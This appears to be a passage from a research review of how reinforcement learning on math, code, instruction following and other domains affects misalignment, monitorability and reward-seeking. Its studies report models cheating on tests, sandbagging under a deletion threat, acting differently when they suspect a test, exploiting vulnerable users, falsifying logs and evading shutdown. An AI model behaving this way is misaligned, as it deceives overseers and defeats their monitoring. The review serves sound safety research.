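**Prior knowledge** affects whether a model learns to cheat because training can reinforce cheating, like abstention, only after the model tries it. Suppose a model tries a working cheat once in 10,000 attempts. Khursheed and colleagues' runs with cheatable tests had 16,000 attempts each (50 updates, 40 tasks per update and eight attempts per task), so the cheat would appear only once or twice per run. If a hint raised the rate to one in 100, the cheat would appear about three times in the first update.

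Knowing about a cheat in advance could also affect what a model learns from using it. A document or hint may lead the model to associate a programming trick with misbehavior in general, whereas a model that finds the trick by itself may learn only the trick. Golechha and colleagues found that reading the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned even before reinforcement learning began, so some of the misalignment in such experiments may come from the documents. But Jose and Stastny found a clear rise in misalignment with prompt hints and no documents, so the documents aren't essential to the effect.

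How a model interprets cheating also seems to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. Jose and Stastny found the same, with scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. If this is right, rewarding a cheat is harmful mainly when the model sees it as wrongdoing. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

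Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then spoke favourably about cheating, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

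**The choice of model** explains some of the disagreement. With the same tasks and hints, Golechha and colleagues found that the Olmo models generally became more misaligned than GPT-OSS 120B, which showed hardly any increase and became less misaligned in one setting that combined documents with hints. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's own training, while the Olmo models had been through only the earlier stages of theirs. OpenAI's training may have kept cheating from leading to other misconduct, but fine-tuning on examples of bad code can still make GPT-OSS 120B broadly misaligned.

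**The tests of misalignment** also differ. Golechha and colleagues stopped counting gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misalignment, which would lower the rates. Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores, including eight from simulated conversations with an AI auditor that they chose partly because they showed differences between models. A score of 0.3 in their study can't be compared directly with a rate of 6% in Golechha and colleagues' study. The choice of test also mattered in OpenAI's o3-mini experiment, where the cheating model seemed perfectly safe on the main test but not on the tests of deception about tools and removal of safety checks.

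None of these explanations is enough by itself. To compare them, researchers could train the same two models with and without hints in the same environments, and give every model all the misalignment tests. They should also include the patched environments, which would show how much of any change comes from coding without cheating. The number of possible cheats would need to stay the same too, because a model that repeats one trick may learn something different from a model that has to find a new one each time. Golechha and colleagues' environments had three cheats, which worked on any problem, while the experiment with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 had many, some of which depended on the task.

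### Exploitable tasks outside ordinary coding

Models can learn to exploit a flawed reward without writing any code. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw. In one, the model could earn a reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. In another, it could copy text to raise an automatic quality score. In the third, it could overstate how often its answers were right, and in the fourth, it could access the record of its score.

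Models often found these flaws without being told about them. Their performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The learned strategies carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. In several cases they were harder to remove when learned by reinforcement learning than when learned by imitating another model. All four games have a reward that the model can raise without doing better work, and programming tests are only one source of such rewards.

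Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, examined more closely which features of an environment matter. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three kinds of conversation. An AI judge played each user and rewarded the model for pleasing that user. Half the users wanted sound advice, while the other half could be exploited because they preferred answers that encouraged a harmful choice or flattered their political views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated the exploitable users than the others.

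Larger models exploited users less in the life-coaching environment (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more in the general advice (+0.81) and political conversation (+0.72) environments. Life coaching and general advice both involved people considering harmful behaviour, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment step by step to find out why the two correlations had opposite signs.

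The researchers first told the model that it was a therapist, and this alone removed the positive correlation. They then added explicit statements that some users were vulnerable, which had a small and unreliable effect. Finally, they removed differences in writing style, such as how strongly a user seemed to want approval. The results came close to those in the life-coaching environment only after this last change. Larger models seem to respond better to a role that calls for caution, but they are also better at detecting subtle signs that a user can be exploited.

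The models could also earn rewards without causing harm, for instance by asking questions that pleased users. In the life-coaching environment, larger models often earned high rewards with safer answers, and prior safety training helped them do so. Two 7-billion-parameter base models without that training exploited users in this environment about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with 7 billion parameters did so very little. The models learned only from their own answers, so training had few harmful suggestions to reinforce in a model that rarely made them.

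That protection was hard to measure in advance. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all treated the two groups of users alike at the start of life-coaching training. The 4-billion-parameter model kept doing so for the first half of the run, then began to exploit the vulnerable users, and by the end it exploited them more than the smaller models did.

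## How does the choice of domain affect honesty and the openness of reasoning?

In one of the cleanest domain ablations so far, training on instruction-following data did more than training on math, code or science to make models' written reasoning reveal what led to their answers. The experiment didn't measure honesty, which seems to depend more on the reward than on the domain. When OpenAI rewarded honesty and related traits only in health conversations, the model also behaved better in coding and other unrelated areas.

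### What monitorability measures

A developer can use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour only if the reasoning shows what drove the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which it does. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured it by adding something to the prompt that tends to change the answer. A second model, the monitor, then read the response and judged whether the addition had influenced it. There were three kinds of test:

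- **Hints.** The prompt points to a wrong answer. It may say that a Stanford professor favours option B, show grading code that accepts only B, or state that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.
- **Sycophancy.** The model judges whether someone in a story behaved badly, after the user has given an opinion. The monitor looks for an admission that the user's view mattered.
- **Sandbagging**, or deliberately doing badly. The prompt warns the model that it will be deleted if it shows advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and says it can give wrong answers to avoid this. The monitor checks whether the reasoning mentions the threat.

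Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score is the true positive rate (how often the monitor detects a real influence) multiplied by the true negative rate (how often it correctly reports no influence). A monitor that always or never reports an influence scores zero.

Xiong and colleagues also correct for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model picks the wrong answer B 10% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint accounts for (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 80% of the B answers given with the hint. If the monitor reports an influence in 60% of those B answers, the true positive rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Suppose the monitor also reports no influence in all the responses without a hint and in 81% of the hinted responses that did not choose B. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of these two proportions,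 √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. The score is the product of the true positive and true negative rates, 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

A model can get a high score and still be dishonest. For example, a model that deliberately gave the user a wrong answer to avoid deletion would do well on the sandbagging test if it stated this plan in its reasoning. The score also leaves out questions on which the hint had no effect, so a model gets no credit for resisting hints.

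### One domain, all four, or all but one

Xiong and colleagues trained two models that already wrote long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They ran GRPO on math, code, science and instruction following separately, on all four together, and on the first three together. Every run had 800 updates, 16 answers per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The reward was for correct answers, with a small bonus for using the required format, and did not depend on how open the model was about its reasoning.

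The table gives changes in the monitorability score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge. The first column is the largest gain in the first 300 updates. The second compares the best later result with that early peak.

| Trained on | Gain, updates 0–300 | Further change, updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |
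| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on math and training on code had the same early effect, but only the code run improved further. The differences are hard to interpret because Xiong and colleagues give no margins of error, and picking the best of several noisy checkpoints exaggerates gains. The score for a single question is especially noisy because it is based on only a few responses. Guan and colleagues later released a filter for questions dominated by noise in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

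Science training lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on the code and sandbagging tests. Training in a domain therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning more open, even in that domain.

Repetition may explain part of this. The science set had 3,600 problems and the other three had 5,000 each. At 128 prompts per update, the science run went through its data about 28 times, the other single-domain runs about 20 times, and the mixed run, which used all four domains, five or six times. The mixed run's larger late gain could come from training on more distinct problems rather than on more domains.

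The best average scores give a clearer view of what instruction-following data adds:

| Starting model | Instruction following only | All except instruction following | All four | All except instruction following, then instruction following only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.542 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.388 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction following to the other three domains raised the peak by 0.09 in one model and 0.08 in the other. Because both models improved by similar amounts, this is better evidence than the single-domain runs, where instruction following alone beat the other three domains combined in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller model. The two-stage runs in the last column scored highest, but they had 1,200 updates instead of 800. The extra training could explain their advantage over training on all four domains at once, since no run continued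 on the first mix for another 600 updates.

### Why instruction following might help

Skill at following instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. Among models trained without instruction-following data, those with better scores on instruction-following tests improved little or not at all in monitorability, and sometimes got worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest that practice at meeting strict constraints makes the reasoning and the answer more consistent with each other.

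Their measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, suggest a less reassuring explanation. The more monitorable checkpoints drew more on the prompt while reasoning and answering, but their answers drew less on the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model that has learned to attend to every detail of a request may mention the hint more often for that reason alone. Its reasoning could then look open while having little influence on the answer.

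To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability generally did better on this test too. The relationship was less consistent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, especially on general knowledge. In the Olmo 3 runs, training on instruction following also gave the lowest unsafe rate, but it is again unclear whether the behaviour improved or a side effect lowered the measured rate.

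### Variation within math

The difficulty of the math problems affected monitorability about as much as the choice of domain did. Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 updates on math sets of different difficulty. The average monitorability score was 0.39 after easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. These scores span 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the early gains across domains, although the two averages cover somewhat different tests.

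Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for training to converge on consistent patterns of reasoning. In most of their tests, checkpoints whose next words were more predictable were also more monitorable.

Longer answers had a smaller effect. Raising the length limit during math training from 4,096 tokens to 6,144 and then 8,192 lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29, while average performance on the capability tests improved slightly. Developers now train with much higher limits, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, so the gains Xiong and colleagues found may not carry over to such models.

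OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling their written reasoning, and that better pretraining lets them solve more problems without written reasoning. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor. Instruction-following training could plausibly also strengthen models' control over their reasoning, since a model that follows instructions closely may follow instructions about what its reasoning should show. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether it does.

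### Does better math or storytelling make an agent more loyal?

An agent acting for someone can fail that person without lying, for example by telling a moving company the most its customer can pay. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two such failures in *Loyal Agents*. The first is leaking private information to the other side in negotiations, disputes and applications. To measure this, a model that has not seen the private record tries to infer its contents from the agent's reply, and a judge scores how much it recovered. The second is making a worse decision because someone has added misleading material to the evidence, such as a fabricated endorsement.

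Math and story training served as controls to test whether greater ability in other areas would improve loyalty. All runs started from Qwen3-4B. Task success measures progress on the user's goal, and the last column shows the average degree to which genuine evidence supported the agent's stated reasons. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Task success | Leakage | Correct decisions | Support for reasons |
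|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.5 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| School math (GSM8K), GRPO | 39.7 | 59.5 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| School math by SFT, then competition math by GRPO | 53.6 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Two story datasets, SFT | 44.4 | 22.4 | 48.8 | 63.3 |
| One story dataset, SFT | 45.7 | 21.3 | 55.8 | 71.1 |
| Loyalty, GRPO | 59.5 | 19.0 | 65.7 | 90.6 |

Neither math run made the agent clearly more loyal. The first raised the GSM8K score from 88.9% to 93.3% but cut task success by 13 points. The second raised the AIME 2026 score from 0 to 14.8%, left task success almost unchanged and lowered the share of correct decisions by 9 points. Because most of the harm showed up on different measures in the two runs, it is hard to explain as a general effect of math training. The SFT stage in the second run may also have contributed to that run's results.

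The changes in leakage in the math runs, a rise of 1.8 points and a fall of 3.8, are too small to interpret. In the loyalty runs, leakage had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three seeds. If the math runs varied as much, both changes could be due to chance.

Story training appears to have reduced leakage by more than half, but mostly because the model wrote less. Task success fell by 7 to 8 points when training included one or both story datasets. The median reply shrank from 116 words to 62, and the share of replies that leaked nothing but achieved little rose from 0.5% to 19.6%. For example, when asked to arrange an urgent heart examination for a patient with chest pain, the model replied that it was not a medical professional. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on stories.

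Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls change the data and the training objective together, so they can't show which of the two made loyalty training work better. They do show that improving at math is not enough. Loyalty training also didn't seem to teach the models to mislead the other side. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training.

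### Rewarding honesty directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied the reverse case, whether the benefits of rewarding good conduct spread. They generated conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, willingness to accept correction and fairness. The conversations cover 12 domains, from health and law to math and creative writing.

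In one example, a user is about to publish an article and asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real. In a good response, the model withdraws the claim and offers only information the user can verify. Each conversation has its own criteria for scoring the response.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning mix. The baseline model had the same starting point and the same amount of computation but trained only on the standard mix. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests outside the training data, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The tests covered deception, cheating, safety and health, and included MASK, the measure of lying under pressure. The trait-trained model did better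 on 14 of the 16 tests based on real user traffic, but its average gain on those 16 was smaller, at 3.6 points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then removed domains from the trait data. A model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health and mental health tests, some of which use criteria written by doctors.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried the opposite, using only health conversations for the 5%. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, and 14 of the gains were significant. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. They write that they were initially surprised that the gains spread from health to other areas.

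In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on the reward, not just on exposure to the conversations. The earlier experiments on math, code and search have few controls this direct.

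### How much of the improvement is honesty?

Part of the trait-trained model's improvement comes from refusing more often. It refused or partly refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that neither model refused, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

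But seven of those tests measure the trained traits themselves, and without them the average gain is about 0.06. The difference almost disappears on the test of deception in reasoning (0.613 for the baseline and 0.610 after trait training), and it is 0.002 on a test of scheming. More frequent refusal may account for most of the improvement on those two tests.

More frequent refusals don't explain the coding result, because the trait-trained model refused those tasks less often than the baseline. The size of that gain is also uncertain because, in the paper's separate monitorability tests, the rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks fell only from 49.7% to 47.3%.

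The statistical tests also don't account for differences between training runs, which could be large. The trait-trained model gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, even though trait conversations had replaced some of its standard training. The traits may help with programming, but two baseline runs with different seeds might also differ by several points.

Trait training also seems to have made reasoning more open. Monitorability, measured with the type of score that Xiong and colleagues used, rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test, from 0.858 to 0.888 on a test of deceptive tool use and from 0.513 to 0.561 on impossible coding tasks. The model therefore doesn't appear to have learned to behave better on the surface while hiding its reasons.

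### Why rewarded honesty may spread more reliably

The simplest explanation is that trait training targets honesty and openness directly, while math training changes them only as a by-product. Trait training rewards the model for being more truthful or more open about its uncertainty. Math training gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the reasoning is candid. Any change in openness then depends on how the weight changes for math happen to affect other behaviour, and details such as problem difficulty and answer length can alter the result.

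Other experiments on rewards fit this explanation. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had become less open because of earlier training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports the opposite effect when the reward favours something the developer did not intend. Rewarded behaviour can also spread beyond math. Shi and colleagues rewarded models for abstaining on impossible math problems, and most of those models also abstained on factual questions.

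Jagadeesh and colleagues go further and propose that many kinds of good conduct share underlying tendencies, so that strengthening a tendency in one domain strengthens it everywhere. Their evidence is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.107. A single factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Some of the improvement could come from a shared tendency, but most of the variation between models is specific to particular tests.

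The choice of model may also matter. Xiong and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI used its own models and a realistic training mix. Honesty about a medical trial and honesty about a failed program may already be connected in a more capable model but not in a small one.

Applying the trait reward only to math or code would help separate these explanations. For example, the reward could depend on whether the model accurately reports which tests its program failed. If this training improved behaviour in health conversations as much as health training improved behaviour on coding tasks, the domain would matter little once honesty was rewarded.

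## Which changes appear whatever the domain?

Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a change that appears in every domain. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader (the program or AI judge that scores it) will reward. This behavior increased during the training of OpenAI's o3, and a mathematical theory predicts that more varied training encourages it. But an attempt to find the same effect in Olmo 3 failed, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to produce it. None of these studies compares separate training runs on math, code and tool use.

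### Evidence that would point to reinforcement learning itself

If reinforcement learning itself causes a change, the change should appear in every run that trains on only math, only code or only agentic tasks, grow as training continues, and persist when researchers leave any one domain out of a mixture. Any one of these signs can mislead on its own. For example, a side effect of math training also grows with the number of math updates, and leaving out one domain may make no difference if another has the same effect.

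Two earlier experiments partly test whether any changes appear in every domain. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, monitorability rose early in every domain they used and in the mixture without instruction following, which is consistent with a shared effect. The unsafe rates of the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models rose in some cases and fell in others, so they show no common shift in harmful compliance, though Latif and colleagues did not test the random-reward control.

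### The grader's wishes against the user's

A model that pursues high scores and a model that does what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops, while in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described the preferences but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

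The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use style f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users oppose it) − logit R(users prefer f, grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it picked out the right party each time.

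They then tested checkpoints from one o3 run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. This comparison matters because later checkpoints might simply learn more from the documents, which should widen all the gaps.

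The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the percentage of samples in which it broke the promise. Each percentage is based on about 300 samples.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
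|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. At the late checkpoint, the documents about completion left the rate close to where it had been, so even without them the model already behaved much like one that expects a reward for finishing.

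In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI measured how often the model wrote about being graded or watched during part of the same run. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment environments. On hard engineering tasks, such remarks stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with this broader reasoning grew while the overall length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

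Thinking about the grader did not always make the model behave worse. In a scenario where the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board, the share of responses with misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. The effects of later alignment training varied by scenario. In the log scenario, it cut reasoning about grading from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario where good test results would block the model's deployment, reasoning about grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

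This reasoning appeared in games, engineering tasks and alignment tests, but it could still come from one kind of training rather than from reinforcement learning in general. All the checkpoints belong to a single run, and there is no matching run without code or without math.

Code is a plausible source of the effect in o3, since programming environments often give the model clear signs of what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues chose coding tests partly for that reason, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on tests that can be cheated could therefore have produced the effect in o3, although OpenAI observed very little successful cheating in the part of the run it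 examined.

### How training spreads a trait it doesn't target

A trait can become more common without any reward for it, provided that answers with the trait tend to score better. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a fixed set of possible answers, it reduces to

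change in trait rate = Cov(w, z) / E[w]

This equation has the same form as Cho and colleagues' formula for the change in safety. Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is again the weight that training gives the answer. Soubki and colleagues found that, in models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely followed the measured trait rates.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and that one round of training weights those answers by w = 1.1 and the others by w = 1. The covariance between including this reasoning and w is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the average of w is 1.01, so the rate rises by 0.009 / 1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points. If the weights stay the same, the rate reaches 50% after 23 rounds and 90% after 46. The curve would look the same whether the reasoning helped a little in every domain or a lot in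 one, so growth over a single run, such as o3's, can't show which domain was responsible.

### Why adding a harmless domain could matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. The goal is to let developers address the causes of misaligned traits.

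An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, predicts that more varied training environments make reward-seeking more likely, and gives a simple model of how this could happen. In it, a language model attempts a task either by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to the task. Each approach has its own chance of success, which rises faster the more the language model uses that approach, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader wins if it starts out more successful and the specific skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win from an equal start if it improves faster.

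With many environments, what the model learns in one also helps in others. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates divided equally among N environments. A trick that works in only one environment benefits from 1,000/N updates. A general strategy benefits from those and, in this invented example, from half the value of every update elsewhere:

| Environments | Updates that improve a local trick | Equivalent updates for a general strategy | Ratio |
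|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 | 50.5 |

With 100 environments instead of 10, the general strategy gets slightly less practice, but the local trick gets only a tenth as much. The essay's model also lets local skills transfer to some extent. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant if it has an average advantage at the start and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

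On this account, adding chemistry questions to a mix of math and code could increase reward-seeking even if no chemistry question rewards anything harmful. Fewer updates would go to skills specific to math and code, and the model would have another domain in which to practise working out what the grader rewards. Researchers who compared training with and without chemistry would find an effect, but almost any other new domain might have had the same one.

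A leave-one-out comparison could also easily miss such an effect. Going from ten environments to nine lowers the ratio in the example only from 5.5 to 5.0, so no single domain would seem to matter. Training on one domain alone would remove the advantage entirely, so a change caused by variety would be weak or absent in single-domain runs. To detect it, researchers could train copies of the same starting model for the same number of updates on 1, 10 or 100 environments, with several random selections at each size. If the results depended on the number of environments but not on which ones were selected, variety would be the cause.

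The theory's weak point is that many useful skills also transfer. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Reading instructions carefully is another such skill. Training on varied environments might mainly strengthen these skills. Another reader objected that thinking about the grader may help only once the model can already do the task, in which case improving the task skill would be more useful. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model that also reasons about the grader. It also assumes that training continues until nothing more changes.

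### Olmo 3 does not show the same trend

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 trained on only four domains, so a lack of variety could explain the result, but so could a shorter run or a less capable model. The result does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces reward-seeking. It can't clear or blame a particular domain, because every later checkpoint had trained on the whole mix.

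Some theorists expect capable agents to develop instrumental goals whatever they are trained to do. These are goals that would help with almost any objective, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Another Olmo 3 study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Think model on 76 tasks that invite it to evade shutdown, hack systems, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or only appear aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

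| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| After preference tuning | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6–50.0 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| Step 450 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1 | 9.2–25.0 |
| Final model | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

Most of the rise that Alparslan and colleagues place early in reinforcement learning happened before it, during preference tuning. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost the same as the rate after preference tuning, and the peak at step 200 is the highest of nine noisy measurements. The later fall they describe is much clearer, from 29 tasks at the end of preference tuning to 9 in the final model.

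The Olmo 3 reinforcement learning data had no safety category, so safety prompts at that stage can't explain the fall. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training, but the researchers did not test its intermediate checkpoints.

They also checked whether task wording could explain the trend. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so wording could affect the trend only if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. The researchers labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and marked prompts that served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these labels explained 15% of the variation in scores, and the effect of a harmful tone changed direction several times during training.

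In a second check, they trained a classifier to recognise the harmful prompts from their scores, then repeatedly removed the pattern it used. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 51.3%, while the average score at every checkpoint stayed the same. But if the calculation subtracts each checkpoint's average before removing the pattern and adds it back afterwards, the averages can't change, so their staying the same doesn't show whether the wording matters.

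The limit of 1,024 tokens per response is a more serious concern. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens across their training mix, so the limit may have cut off many responses before they reached a plan. If training made the model analyse a task for longer before proposing a plan, the truncated responses would contain fewer instrumental plans even if the final answers hadn't changed. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88.2% of the final model's responses but on only 55.3% at step 200.

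This fall in instrumental responses doesn't contradict the rise of reward-seeking in o3, because a model that recognises a test and gives the answer it expects the grader to want would do well on these 76 tasks. The fall also doesn't show which of math, code, instruction following or chat reduced the instrumental responses, since the model trained on all four throughout. Running the same tasks on the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models would be an inexpensive first step towards finding out.

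### Does training on math, code and questions erase earlier alignment?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) varies what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the later stages. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, and a second copy on the same number in which they choose the misaligned action. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on math, coding and question answering, with no safety training. They ended up with similar scores on science questions and competitive programming.

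The effect of the documents persisted on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The model trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, although the gap was smaller than in the earlier work that the documents came from. The gap was even smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook.

The two models scored about the same on most of the chat tests, but the model trained on text about aligned AI did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a set of difficult ethical trade-offs. On tests where the models act as agents, the average scores of all three models were not significantly different.

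So the shared stage did not erase every difference, and where no gap remains, the gap may have been small to begin with. For example, training on a document about an AI that chooses honesty may affect how a model answers questions about such an AI without affecting how it behaves as an agent. The shared stage also included SFT, so any fading can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even though none of the training targeted safety. If the improvement is real, it may be another change that doesn't depend on safety data. But it could have come from better reasoning or from a growing ability to recognise tests, which was also seen in o3.

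All three models had the same mix of math, coding and questions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the documents and can't reveal the effect of any domain. To measure that, OpenAI could follow each set of documents with reinforcement learning on one domain d at a time. If A is a model's alignment score, the share of the original difference that survives is

[A(aligned documents, then d) − A(misaligned documents, then d)] / [A(aligned documents) − A(misaligned documents)]

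If the shares are similar for math, coding and question answering, that would suggest the loss comes from reinforcement learning in general. The calculation is meaningful only for tests where the documents made a clear difference to begin with.
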